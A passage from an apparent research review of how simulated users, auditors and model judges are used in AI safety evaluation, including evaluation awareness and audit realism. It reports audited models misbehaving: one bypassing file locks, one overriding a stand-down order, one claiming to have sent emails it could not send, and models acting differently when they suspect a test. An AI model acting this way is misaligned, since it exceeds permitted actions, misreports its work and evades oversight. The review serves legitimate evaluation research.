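Fidelity problems also appear in security and privacy research, which is closer to safety. Some security researchers have suggested using simulated people as "crash dummies" for testing products. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked whether these simulated people behave like real ones, using 30 tests built from 15 published studies of human participants. One of those studies found that people reveal more about themselves on a casual-looking web page than on a professional-looking one.

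Twelve models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100. Larger and newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-4.1 scored 50, while the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini scored 61. In the scores for behaviour, a simulation gets 50 if the experimental change has no effect. Above 50, the score rises with the size of the simulated effect, so a model that exaggerates a human tendency can outscore one that reproduces it accurately.

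The description of the simulated person sometimes determined the result. In one test, participants choose whether to give real or fake information to a website. When the descriptions covered people's general attitude to privacy, at least 99 of 100 simulated people gave fake information, whether or not the site linked to a privacy policy. When Li and colleagues wrote the descriptions with this decision in mind, all 100 gave fake information without the link, but only 21 did with it. An evaluator who didn't already know the result with real people would have had no way to choose between the two sets of descriptions.

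### Training a model on real users' messages

If assistant training causes the shared error, a model trained to write like a user might avoid it. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) built such a model in *Flipping the Dialogue*, using WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Removing near-duplicates left 384,336 conversations, and they trained on about 344,000 of them.

A chatbot normally learns to write the assistant's next reply. Naous and colleagues instead trained a model, UserLM-8b, to predict the user's next message from the conversation so far and a summary of what the user wanted. GPT-4o wrote these summaries, leaving out the details. UserLM-8b also learned to produce a special marker where the real user had stopped replying.

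UserLM-8b predicted the words of real users in a different collection of conversations better than an assistant model of the same size from the same family did. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, was 7.4, compared with 36.3 for the assistant model. UserLM-8b's opening messages also varied about as much as real users' did, while GPT-4o's varied considerably less.

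Another experiment supports the idea that assistant training is part of the problem. Naous and colleagues trained some user models from a base model, which had only learned to predict text, and others from a version already trained as an assistant. Those that started from the base model better predicted what users would type. Better assistants also tended to make worse simulated users.

The choice of simulator greatly affected measured performance. GPT-4o, acting as the assistant, solved 74.6 percent of coding and mathematics tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4 percent when UserLM-8b did. UserLM-8b's requests were less direct, and GPT-4o often failed to work out what the user wanted.

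A simulator can make tasks harder by being a bad user, so a lower success rate for the agent is not necessarily more accurate. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 31 simulators, including UserLM-8b, with people on the same tasks. UserLM-8b scored only 61.7 on the User-Sim Index, lower than most of the general-purpose models. It used nearly twice as many order numbers, emails and similar details per message as people did, and sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8b, and with three other models designed to imitate people, than it did with real people. The researchers attributed this to the models' difficulty in following a complicated role rather than to more lifelike behaviour.

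So on τ-bench, ordinary models mostly made the agent look too good, and the specially trained ones made it look too bad. UserLM-8b may have done poorly because its training didn't match the test. It was trained on conversations in which people used ChatGPT for their own purposes, with only a vague summary of each person's goal, whereas a τ-bench customer has a detailed brief to follow. It is also small, and Naous and colleagues found that a larger version predicted users better than a smaller one. A larger model trained on real customers might play them better, but researchers would again need people to check it.

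### Correcting the average with human data

The second remedy is to leave the simulator's errors in place and measure their size. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) describe a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many easily obtained predictions. They developed it for fields such as astronomy and protein research. For a simple average, it is the same as the difference estimator, which survey statisticians already used.

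The evaluators run the simulator on a large number of cases. On a smaller, matched set, both a person and the simulator play the user, with the same brief and the same target. The corrected estimate is

corrected rate = F + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

where F is the failure rate in the large simulated set and n is the number of matched cases. Yᵢ is 1 if the target failed with the person in case i and 0 if it didn't, and fᵢ is the same for the simulator. The second part of the formula is the average human-minus-simulated difference.

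In an invented example, a chatbot fails in 4 percent of 5,000 simulated chats. In 200 matched cases, it fails 18 times with people and 10 times with the simulator. The average difference is 8/200, or 4 percentage points. Adding this to the simulated rate gives a corrected failure rate of 8 percent.

The human data alone would give 18/200, or 9 percent. The corrected figure is lower because the simulator failed in 5 percent of the matched cases but only 4 percent of the large set, which suggests the matched cases happened to be slightly harder than usual.

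The standard error of the corrected rate, which describes its likely distance from the true rate, is

√(s²_d/n + s²_f/N)

where s²_d is the variance of the human-minus-simulated differences, s²_f is the variance of the simulated results, and N is the size of the large set. The first variance depends on whether the person and the simulator had trouble in the same cases. Suppose 8 of the failures were shared. Then the chatbot failed with only the person in 10 cases and with only the simulator in 2, so the two results differed in 12 cases. This gives

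s²_d = 12/200 − 0.04² = 0.0584

and a standard error of √(0.0584/200 + 0.0384/5000), or 1.7 percentage points. Using the human data alone would give 2.0 points.

If only one failure was shared, the totals of 18 and 10 and the corrected rate of 8 percent stay the same. But the two results differ in 26 cases, which raises the standard error to 2.5 points. The evaluators would have gotten a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulator.

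| | 8 shared failures | 1 shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Failed with both | 8 | 1 |
| Failed with the person only | 10 | 17 |
| Failed with the simulator only | 2 | 9 |
| Failed with neither | 180 | 173 |
| Standard error, human data alone | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Standard error, corrected | 1.7 points | 2.5 points |
| Standard error, corrected with the best weight | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |

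The last row shows how to avoid this loss. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) modifies the method by multiplying every simulated result by a weight, λ. A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. Any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, and a suitable one guarantees that the estimate's variance is no larger than with human data alone. In the example, the best weight is about 0.72 with eight shared failures and about 0.01 with one. Evaluators must estimate the best weight from their data, so the guarantee holds only approximately when there are very few matched cases.

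Other researchers have connected the method with simulated participants. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses when language-model simulations can count as evidence about human behaviour, and cites both the original method and the weighted version.

The correction removes an error that all the simulators share, which averaging over simulators can't do. If the simulator always makes the target look 4 points too safe, the matched cases show the gap and the formula corrects for it. Because the method makes no assumption about how good the simulator is, a poor one makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it.

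The simulator helps more when it and real people have trouble in the same cases. In the example, the unweighted correction beats the human data alone only if at least six of the simulator's ten failures are in cases where real people also fail. A simulator could have exactly the right overall failure rate and still be useless here if it failed in the wrong cases. Evaluators who plan to use the correction should therefore care more about case-by-case agreement than about matching the population. They can improve that agreement by averaging several simulator runs on each case, which removes some of the random variation.

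In the example, the evaluators would need about 273 human conversations to reach the same precision with people alone, so the 5,000 simulated chats replaced only about 73. Running 50,000 simulated chats would hardly change this, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 matched cases.

### Where the correction stops working

Angelopoulos and colleagues assume, in the basic version of the method, that the matched cases and the large set are random samples from the same source. If evaluators match only short, easy conversations because those are cheaper, they will measure the simulator's error on easy conversations and apply it to all conversations. Evaluators can choose easy and hard cases deliberately, as long as they correct each group separately and then combine the groups in the right proportions.

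The real users on whom a correction is based must also be representative of the people the agent will serve. In *Lost in Simulation*, a correction based only on speakers of Standard American English would have raised the simulated success rate from 50 to 50.6 percent. The agent's actual success rate with speakers of African American Vernacular English was 39.4 percent, so the correction would have made the estimate less accurate for them.

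Researchers must not use the matched cases to build the simulator. If they adjust its prompt until it agrees with 200 human conversations, it will agree with those better than with new ones, and the error measured on them will be too small. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* also recommends using separate human conversations for improving a simulator and for evaluating it.

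A correction measured with one chatbot may also be wrong for the next. Teja and colleagues showed that a simulated customer made many more mistakes when the assistant's replies were terse. A laboratory that tests a new model every few months will therefore need new human conversations each time, or at least enough to check that the old correction still holds. Correcting an average does not make simulated people suitable for every kind of experiment, since changing what a researcher tells them can also change what sort of person the model plays.

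Rare failures are the hardest case for safety testing. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 1,000 conversations. In 200 matched cases, people would most likely see no failures. The evaluators could then conclude only that the true rate is probably below about 1.5 percent. If the simulator also saw none in those cases, the formula would leave the simulated rate unchanged, however wrong it was. The evaluators would need 10,000 human conversations to expect even ten failures.

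## Whether the tested system sees through the simulation

A Wizard-of-Oz study fails if participants work out that a person is operating the machine, even when the wizard is consistent and well trained. Researchers usually check for this by asking participants afterwards. Kelley did so in his interviews and heard no serious doubts.

The answers can also show whether disbelief matters. In the experiment mentioned earlier that paid participants for a correct guess, many were suspicious, but their suspicion apparently did no harm.

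### A robot that admits to having a wizard

In *Questioning Wizard of Oz* (Nasir, Oppliger and colleagues, 2022), 29 students and staff at EPFL, a Swiss university, each teamed up with a small robot to play Connect 4 against a computer. The robot suggested moves, and after the game it asked participants to prove that they were human. A hidden wizard controlled the robot in every session. At the start, the robot told 11 participants that a human was controlling it and nine that it was fully autonomous. It told the other nine nothing about how it was controlled.

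Over the whole game, the three groups followed the robot's suggestions about equally often. In the second round, when the robot gave slightly bad advice, participants who believed its claim to be autonomous followed it less than those who had been told nothing about who controlled it. In the third round, after a defeat, participants who knew about the wizard were more reluctant to follow it. People also tried harder to prove they were human to a robot that claimed to be autonomous than to one that admitted to a wizard. The groups did not differ significantly in how likeable, intelligent or trustworthy they rated the robot.

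With about ten people per group and many comparisons, a few differences of this size could easily arise by chance, and the study could have missed real ones. Its most useful result comes from a question at the end, which asked whether a human had probably controlled the robot:

| What the robot said | Participant thought it autonomous | Unsure | Participant thought a human controlled it |
|---|---|---|---|
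| It was autonomous | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| A human controlled it | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Nothing | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Only three of the 11 participants who were told the truth believed it, so researchers can't infer what participants believe from what they were told. Those beliefs can matter. Nasir and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which children rated a robot as less intelligent once they learned that a person had been operating it.

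### When the target suspects a test

In an automated safety test, the target is deceived, as the participant is in a Wizard-of-Oz study. Evaluation awareness means that the target recognises it is in a test. The target may state this, for example by writing in its reasoning that the user seems invented, or it may write nothing about it.

A target's awareness that it is being tested mainly weakens the evidence from audits that find no misbehaviour. Suppose a target behaves well in all of 1,000 audits. If it took every one for real use, evaluators could be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3 percent of such situations. But if it recognised 950 of them as tests, and would have behaved well in those however it behaves in real use, only the other 50 are informative, and the limit rises to about 6 percent.

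Failures are usually easier to interpret, since a target that misbehaves while suspecting a test has still misbehaved. But *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may misbehave because it has noticed that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

When Anthropic handed Petri over, it wrote that researchers can no longer see how a model behaves in general once the model knows about the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

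This is too strong as a general rule, because awareness doesn't always change behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026), which measures how far models' own values bias their answers, reports that the bias fell greatly in almost all the models when a note in each prompt said it was part of an evaluation. But Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite work in which researchers inserted statements of awareness into open models' reasoning, or removed them, and the answers changed little or not at all. An explicit note may also have more effect than a private suspicion, since it is close to an instruction to be careful. The 6 percent limit in the example is therefore a worst case, but a clean result alone can't show how close the test is to that worst case.

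Counting the target's remarks about being tested doesn't reliably show whether it recognizes a test, either. Donnelly and colleagues report a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. Claude Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned an evaluation in 11.0 percent of cases, and Opus 4.6 did so in 2.3 percent. When the institute asked the models after the interaction, however, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent. A developer who looked only at spontaneous remarks would have concluded that the tests had become more convincing.

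### Comparing an audit with a real conversation

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used a measure that does not wait for the target to volunteer anything. A judge reads two transcripts, one from an audit and one from a genuine conversation, and ranks them by how realistic they look. The realism win rate is

W = pairings in which the audit looks more realistic / all pairings

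Ahlqvist and colleagues use another instance of the target as the judge, since the target is the model that the audit has to deceive. If the judge cannot tell the transcripts apart, the audits' win rate is about 50 percent. A win rate of 5 percent means the judge picks out the audit 19 times in 20.

When Kissane and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate single transcripts, it sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests. Comparing pairs reduces this problem, because a judge that would label every transcript a test still has to choose between the two.

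The 50 percent benchmark holds only if the genuine conversations are of the same kind as the audits. Kissane and colleagues also compared genuine conversations with each other, and Sonnet 4.5 judged harmful requests from real people less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. An audit about a harmful request might therefore have a win rate well below 50 percent even if a real person had written all the user's messages. The judge also has an advantage over the target because it has a genuine transcript for comparison and the information that one of the two is a test. The win rate is therefore better evidence of what the target could notice during the audit than of what it did notice.

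Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separated suspicion caused by the environment, such as an overly convenient tool or a fake-looking search result, from suspicion caused by the task itself. To isolate the environment, they took real coding jobs that their colleagues had given to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had an auditor re-create them in a copy of its working environment. Most models did worse than chance at telling the re-creations from the originals, and the best was right 62 percent of the time. When the auditor used the same environment for scenarios that invited the tested model to sabotage safety research, all the models found the audits more test-like than real use.

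### Giving the auditor real materials

Kissane and colleagues gave Petri's auditor a library of real system prompts, tools and files to copy or adapt, rather than leaving it to invent the target's. In five scenarios, each with a coding test that no honest solution could pass, the average win rate rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. The library also did better than the realism filter from Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), in which a separate model blocks implausible actions by the auditor and asks for a rewrite.

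The judge's reasoning suggests why the library helped. The most noticeable change was that the judge called the audit "too clean" less often. However, it pointed out inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a real codebase gives the auditor more to keep track of.

The more realistic audits did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. This is mildly reassuring about the older, less realistic audits, but the judge still spotted about two-thirds of the improved ones. A model that behaves differently only when it is nearly certain it is in real use might have behaved the same way in both kinds of audit.

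Better materials helped much less when the task itself was suspicious. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate with the library stayed near zero. Making the scenario more plausible raised the rate to 15.0 percent, and adding the library then raised it to 19.3 percent.

For five sycophancy scenarios, Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a file of messages written by real users in unusual or vulnerable situations. When the judge saw only the user's first message, the file did not substantially improve the win rate. The auditor can copy a real system prompt word for word, but it still has to write a new message for a new person, and examples of other people's messages were not enough to make that message convincing.

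### Letting the target criticise the audit

An auditor may not know what is giving it away. The procedure that Ahlqvist and colleagues call critique refinement gets this information from the model being tested:

1. The auditor drafts its next action, such as a user message or a tool result.
2. A separate instance of the target reads the conversation with the draft and explains how to make it look more like real use.
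3. The auditor revises the draft.
4. An instance of the target compares the two versions and keeps the more convincing one.

In the main version, four drafts each go through two rounds of criticism, and a knockout contest then selects one. The instance under test sees only the winning draft. This process repeats at every turn.

Their other technique, DISH, addresses the environment by running the target inside a real coding program, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, and intercepting the traffic between the program and the model. The system prompt, tool descriptions and automatic reminders are therefore real, but the auditor still writes the user's messages and the tool results.

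Both techniques raised the win rate, though it stayed far below one half. The two pairs of columns use different sets of scenarios:

| Target | Petri, all scenarios | With critique refinement | Petri, coding scenarios | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

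There were few coding scenarios, so only the DISH results for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are statistically significant. Using both techniques together gave every target its highest win rate in those scenarios, but GPT-5.5's was only 9 percent.

Suspicious tasks can't explain the whole gap. Ahlqvist and colleagues had the auditor re-create 50 ordinary coding sessions from the user's real first message. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, sessions re-created with the best single technique won less than 20 percent of comparisons with the originals. Souly and colleagues had come close to chance on a similar exercise with older models. The two studies differ in other ways, but an environment that is realistic enough for one generation of models may well not be realistic enough for the next.

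Stated awareness can also fall while the tests remain easy to recognize. In an alternative version of critique refinement, Claude Opus 4.7's average score for stating awareness fell from 19 percent of the scale to under 1 percent. But the audits still won only 11 percent of comparisons, because another instance of the model, when asked to look for the tests, found nearly nine in ten.

### When the audit drifts from its purpose

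The most realistic next message often has nothing to do with the test. If the user of a coding agent asks for another bug fix, the conversation looks realistic, but the evaluators learn nothing about sabotage. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore scored how closely each audit kept to its seed instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1. Critique refinement lowered this score modestly for three targets. For GPT-5.5, it fell from 0.88 to 0.73.

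They traced the larger fall to GPT-5.5's work as a critic. When Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques instead, the audits of GPT-5.5 followed their instructions much more closely. Opus 4.8 mentioned the scenario's specific goal in 49 percent of its critiques, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5.5. In Wizard-of-Oz terms, this is wizard error introduced by a helper who gives the wizard good acting advice but rarely mentions the scenario's goal.

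The gains in realism remained in the scenarios where the audits stayed on course, so drift doesn't explain them. But because of drift, evaluators who optimise for realism should check whether each audit still carried out the test.

Searching harder for failures can also make an audit less realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the ordinary auditor a computing budget similar to that of the refined audits, letting it continue for 235 turns and rewind without limit. Its most successful branches drew out more misbehaviour than the refined audits but were less realistic. For Sonnet 4.6, even the most realistic branch from each audit won only 18 percent of comparisons, while audits with critique refinement won 28 percent.

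### More realism, different misbehaviour

Critique refinement changed what the targets did wrong. The average score for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. The audits changed in much the same way for each target that Ahlqvist and colleagues examined closely. Simulated users showed less harmful intent, applied less pressure and took longer to reach the key request.

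In one scenario, the target was the shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. The ordinary audit made this explicit, and Sonnet 4.6 refused nine times. In the refined audit, the system prompt read like that of any online shop, and the customer said they "only want vendors w solid reviews". Sonnet 4.6 searched the listings and returned a ranked table of drug sellers, then corrected itself a turn later. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still refused.

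GPT-5.5 had tended to fail in more dramatic situations. In one, it was the monitoring system of a power station and found evidence of falsified emissions reports, but a director ordered it to stand down. When it learned that another false report was due in an hour, it overrode the order and alerted the regulator. In the refined version, nobody gave such an order, no emissions limit had been exceeded, and the plant manager was available. GPT-5.5 raised one alert through the approved channel and left the decision to management.

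In long office tasks, Opus 4.8 sometimes reported work it had not done. In one case it reported emailing a notice to two people, though it had no email tool. The ordinary audits had been too short to reveal these failures.

Critique refinement changed the request as well as its realism, so the new failures may not be behaviour that the targets had been hiding while they knew about the test. A polite customer on an ordinary-looking website is a different test from a blunt demand for drugs, and Sonnet 4.6 might have failed the first even if it had suspected an audit. More realism also doesn't always uncover more misbehaviour. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a study of Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges reduced measured sabotage to almost nothing. To measure the effect of awareness alone, researchers would have to keep the request the same and change only the clues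 that give the test away.

### Starting from a real session

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) starts each test from a real person's conversation. Lim and Neo took 100 public coding sessions, cut each one off partway through and had an auditor continue as the user for at most three exchanges. The auditor had to keep to the user's tone and the state of the project while steering towards one of three situations. In one, the target had to change a file but found it locked. Running each session with all three situations and three targets produced 900 audits.

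A judge compared 90 of the 900 audits, based on ten sessions, with 30 other genuine sessions each. The audits won 42 percent of these comparisons. The ten source sessions won 43 percent, which is a better benchmark than 50 percent because it shows how genuine material fares with this judge. Audits that Petri's auditor built from scratch for the same situations won 29 percent. The target wondered whether it was in a test in five of the 900 audits and in one of the 100 unaltered sessions.

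The comparison made it fairly easy for the auditor to pass as real, because each transcript included the start of the real session. The judge was a third model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had also played the auditor. Invented audits won 29 percent of the time with this judge, but only 1 or 2 percent of the time with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the other study, so DeepSeek may be bad at spotting tests. A target could also notice something that the judge wasn't looking for, such as a history that the target had not written. Claude had written the agent's replies in every original session, and none of the three targets was a Claude model.

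The targets still misbehaved in these quiet situations. They got around the file's lock in 87 to 94 percent of audits. When Lim and Neo added a written rule against changing locked files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so, but Kimi K3 still did it in 13 of 100. The quiet situations also had a drawback, as critique refinement did. In another situation, the target was supposed to find a colleague's password or access key in a nearby file, but the auditor sometimes played its part so gently that the target never came across it.

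### Realism without fidelity, and fidelity without realism

A high win rate means that some model judges a simulated conversation to be like real use, but fidelity depends on how people behave. Two hard cases show that a simulation can have either one without the other.

Suppose a chatbot treats full, thoughtful sentences as typical of distressed teenagers. An auditor that writes such sentences will pass as a teenager, although few teenagers may write that way. Critique refinement could even make the problem worse. If the auditor produced the fragments and abrupt changes of subject that a real teenager might type, the critic might label them artificial and prompt a smoother version. Each round would then make the test seem more realistic while making the auditor less like a real teenager.

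A target can also take a real person's message for a test. Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 the opening messages of real but harmful conversations from the WildChat collection. Both models stated at least once that they might be in an evaluation, but only in about 1 percent of cases overall. Donnelly and colleagues found a higher rate with the open model Qwen3.5-27B, whose reasoning mentioned an intention to evaluate it for 9.5 percent of WildChat prompts. Some of those users may have been testing the chatbot, so some of these suspicions may have been correct.

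| | Target takes it for real use | Target takes it for a test |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves like real users | A replayed request for help with code | A replayed harmful request |
| Behaves unlike real users | A teenager who writes as the chatbot expects | A user who announces a criminal plan in the first message |

Suspicion of a genuine message doesn't necessarily spoil a test. If the same request from a real user would make the target equally suspicious, that user would get the same cautious reply. Souly and colleagues make this argument about suspicion that comes from the task. Evaluators should therefore try to match the level of suspicion in real use, which may be above zero. A target that trusted simulated users more than real ones would also give misleading results.

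Continuation audits could also help measure fidelity. Each original session includes what the user wrote after the cut. If researchers let the auditor continue without steering towards misbehaviour, they could compare its next message with the user's, as Kruff and colleagues did with search queries. This would work for only one message, because the two conversations diverge after that.

### Debriefing a model

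The nearest equivalent of Kelley's interview is to ask the target, at the end of a finished transcript, whether the transcript came from a test. The question can't affect the conversation, which is already over. Evaluators can also ask separate copies of the target many different questions, whereas a human participant who has been asked one question about a hidden operator will interpret the next one differently.

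The wording of the question greatly affects how often a model classifies a transcript as a test. Li and colleagues assembled 20 such questions for *EvalDetectBench*, four of them from an earlier benchmark. On two benchmarks based on practical work, GPT-5.4 classified at most 5 percent of transcripts as tests when asked about the motivation behind the conversation, but over 89 percent of the same transcripts when asked about its origin. Both answers are defensible, because someone can turn a real job into a benchmark. An evaluator who asked only one of the questions would have reported either almost no awareness or almost complete awareness.

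Asking a model whether it is being tested may also create the suspicion that the question is meant to measure. Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent of tests when asked and mentioned 2.3 percent on its own. It may have recognized some of the others without saying so, and may have concluded that some were tests only because the question led it to look for clues. Researchers can't tell from the answers how much of the difference each explains. They have the same problem with human participants, since asking "Did anything seem odd?" can make an innocent pause seem odd in hindsight.

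Evaluators can partly correct for this by asking the target the same question about real conversations. If a target labels 45 percent of audits as tests but also labels 40 percent of real conversations that way, most of its suspicion has little to do with the audits. A rate of only 5 percent for real conversations would mean that the target is detecting differences between them and the audits. Li and colleagues measure this as the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the 12 models they tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89.

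This score doesn't change if the question makes all conversations look more suspicious by the same amount. But the question can bias the score if it casts more doubt on ambiguous real conversations than on obvious tests. The method also relies on the model answering honestly, which Li and colleagues say nobody has tested.

Reading a model's internal activity would avoid the question. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of six open models. This shows that the models process the two kinds of prompt differently, but not that a model recognised a particular test. To study individual cases, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it thought it was in an evaluation, and not to mention evaluations in its reasoning. They tried three families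 of methods for predicting the symbol from the model's internal activity, and none did so reliably, although the model responded to fairly obvious clues.

The other half of the human check compares participants who believed the simulation with those who doubted it, and this is easier to carry over to AI tests. Evaluators can compare audits in which the target's output expressed suspicion with those in which it didn't. However, the audits with expressed suspicion will often have the most extreme requests, so a difference in behaviour may come from the requests rather than the suspicion.

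An experiment like the one with the robot avoids this problem. Evaluators could run each scenario three times, once telling the target that it is being tested, once telling it that the use is real, and once telling it nothing. *Value Leakage* used a note to set up two of these three conditions.

But most participants who heard about the robot's wizard still did not believe there was one, and a target may not believe an announcement either. When Donnelly and colleagues told their trained model that it was being evaluated, the share of answers with the symbol rose from 5 to 94 percent on a set of harmful requests. In scenarios where the model acted as an agent and could misbehave, the share rose only from 0.2 to 0.4 percent. The model may not have believed the announcement there, or it may not have learned to use the symbol in that kind of task. If a target behaves the same way whatever it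 is told, evaluators still need to find out whether it believed them.

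## Models that stand in for human raters

A judge reads only finished conversations, so unlike a simulated user, it can't affect what the target does. Its counterpart in a Wizard-of-Oz study is the researcher who codes the transcripts afterwards.

This makes a judge much easier to check. Besides hiding the target's name, evaluators can rerun the judge on the same transcript, or translate the transcript and see whether the score changes. They can also ask a person to score the same text, which is impossible with a simulated user.

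Judges sometimes fail even the simplest of these checks. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) gave judges from four families of open models two replies to the same prompt and asked which was better. When they swapped the order of the replies, the judges chose a different winner in 55.4 percent of cases. Random choices would differ about 50 percent of the time, so the judges were partly responding to position. The models were fairly old, and newer ones may do better.

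### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two judges label the same 100 conversations as safe or harmful and agree on 96. This agreement is less impressive if each judge calls only a few conversations harmful, because they would agree on most of the 100 even if they picked those few at random.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement, the share of conversations on which the two labels differ. Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, which is how often two labels drawn at random from all the labels given would differ. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

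Say both judges call 96 conversations safe, and each flags two that the other passes. Then Dₒ is 0.04. The pool contains 200 labels, of which 4 are "harmful", so

Dₑ = 2 × 4 × 196 / (200 × 199) = 0.039

and alpha is about −0.02. The same raw agreement can produce very different values:

| Both say safe | Both say harmful | Judges differ | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0 | 4 | 96% | −0.02 |
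| 94 | 2 | 4 | 96% | 0.48 |
| 48 | 48 | 4 | 96% | 0.92 |

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judges assess replies to about 350 prompts, in English and five translations. One judge, Command-A, was asked whether replies to requests for advice were refusals. Its answers matched across languages 99.9 percent of the time, but the alpha was 0.00. Almost none of the replies were refusals, so the test couldn't show whether Command-A could recognise a refusal.

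Evaluators can avoid this by checking the judge on a sample with many harmful conversations. But good agreement on such a sample doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of how often a rare failure occurs. A judge that catches 95 percent of failures and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe conversations would agree with people 95 percent of the time on a sample split evenly between the two. In 10,000 conversations with 100 real failures, the same judge would raise 95 correct flags and 495 false ones, giving a measured failure rate of 5.9 percent instead of 1 percent.

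Knowing both error rates allows a correction:

true rate = (0.059 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.01

However, the correction is sensitive to errors in the judge's assumed false-positive rate. If evaluators mistakenly thought the judge flagged 4 percent of safe conversations, their corrected estimate would be 2.1 percent, twice the true figure.

### How closely judges match people

On some safety rubrics, model judges agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people each checked 30 chatbot replies for violations of a rubric, with two people reading each reply. The judge agreed with people in 86.7 percent of 180 comparisons, and people agreed with each other in 88.9 percent of 90. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement between two raters and is read much like alpha, was 0.71 between the judge and people and 0.76 between people. *Chain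 of Risk* (2026) reports slightly more agreement between judges and people (86.7 percent) than among three people (84.3 percent) on the severity of final answers. That check used only 80 samples, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Average agreement with humans over a whole rubric can hide low agreement on some criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested language models as judges of replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Three judges agreed with the human consensus at kappas of 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75, and their majority vote at 0.74. For single criteria, the vote's kappa ranged from 0.34 for "Embellishes" to 0.97 for "No Referral". A missing referral is probably easier to define than an embellishment.

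A kappa below 1 can reflect the human rater's errors as well as the judge's. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) re-examined 33 replies on which a person and a judge had disagreed, and found that both had applied the rubric inconsistently. The judge had labelled a joke as a refusal, and the person had labelled a reply as a request for clarification even though it gave instructions for hanging a picture before asking about the wall.

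### Favouring the same family

A developer that uses its own model as the judge may get a flattering result. But a Qwen judge may also prefer Qwen's replies because they are better. Awuni and colleagues therefore had different judges compare the same replies. Qwen's replies won 62.0 percent of comparisons when Qwen was the judge and 54.4 percent with the other three judges.

All four families showed such an advantage, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points across 9,312 judgments. It remained after the researchers accounted for which reply people had preferred without knowing its source. Familiarity may partly explain the advantage, since text from a judge's own family was much more predictable to that judge.

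Other results are mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges scored other models in their families higher after controlling for quality, but that Llama 3 8B scored its own replies lower. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of judges favouring their own families, but it compared overall failure rates, which might not reveal an advantage of a few points. Evaluators can't assume that one correction suits every judge, but they can rescore the same transcripts with a judge from another company at little expense.

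### Panels that make the same mistakes

Using several judges helps less than their number suggests. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 in a panel of ten, which makes it worth about 3.5.

More capable judges did not make more independent errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92 percent accuracy on 400 general comparisons but only 71 percent on 300 about safety, where their errors had a correlation of 0.60. At that correlation, the three provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 68 percent of the time, slightly less often than the average member. Adding weaker open models helped on the safety comparisons, where a mixed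 panel of 11 reached 71.3 percent accuracy, compared with 67.3 percent for its six frontier models alone.

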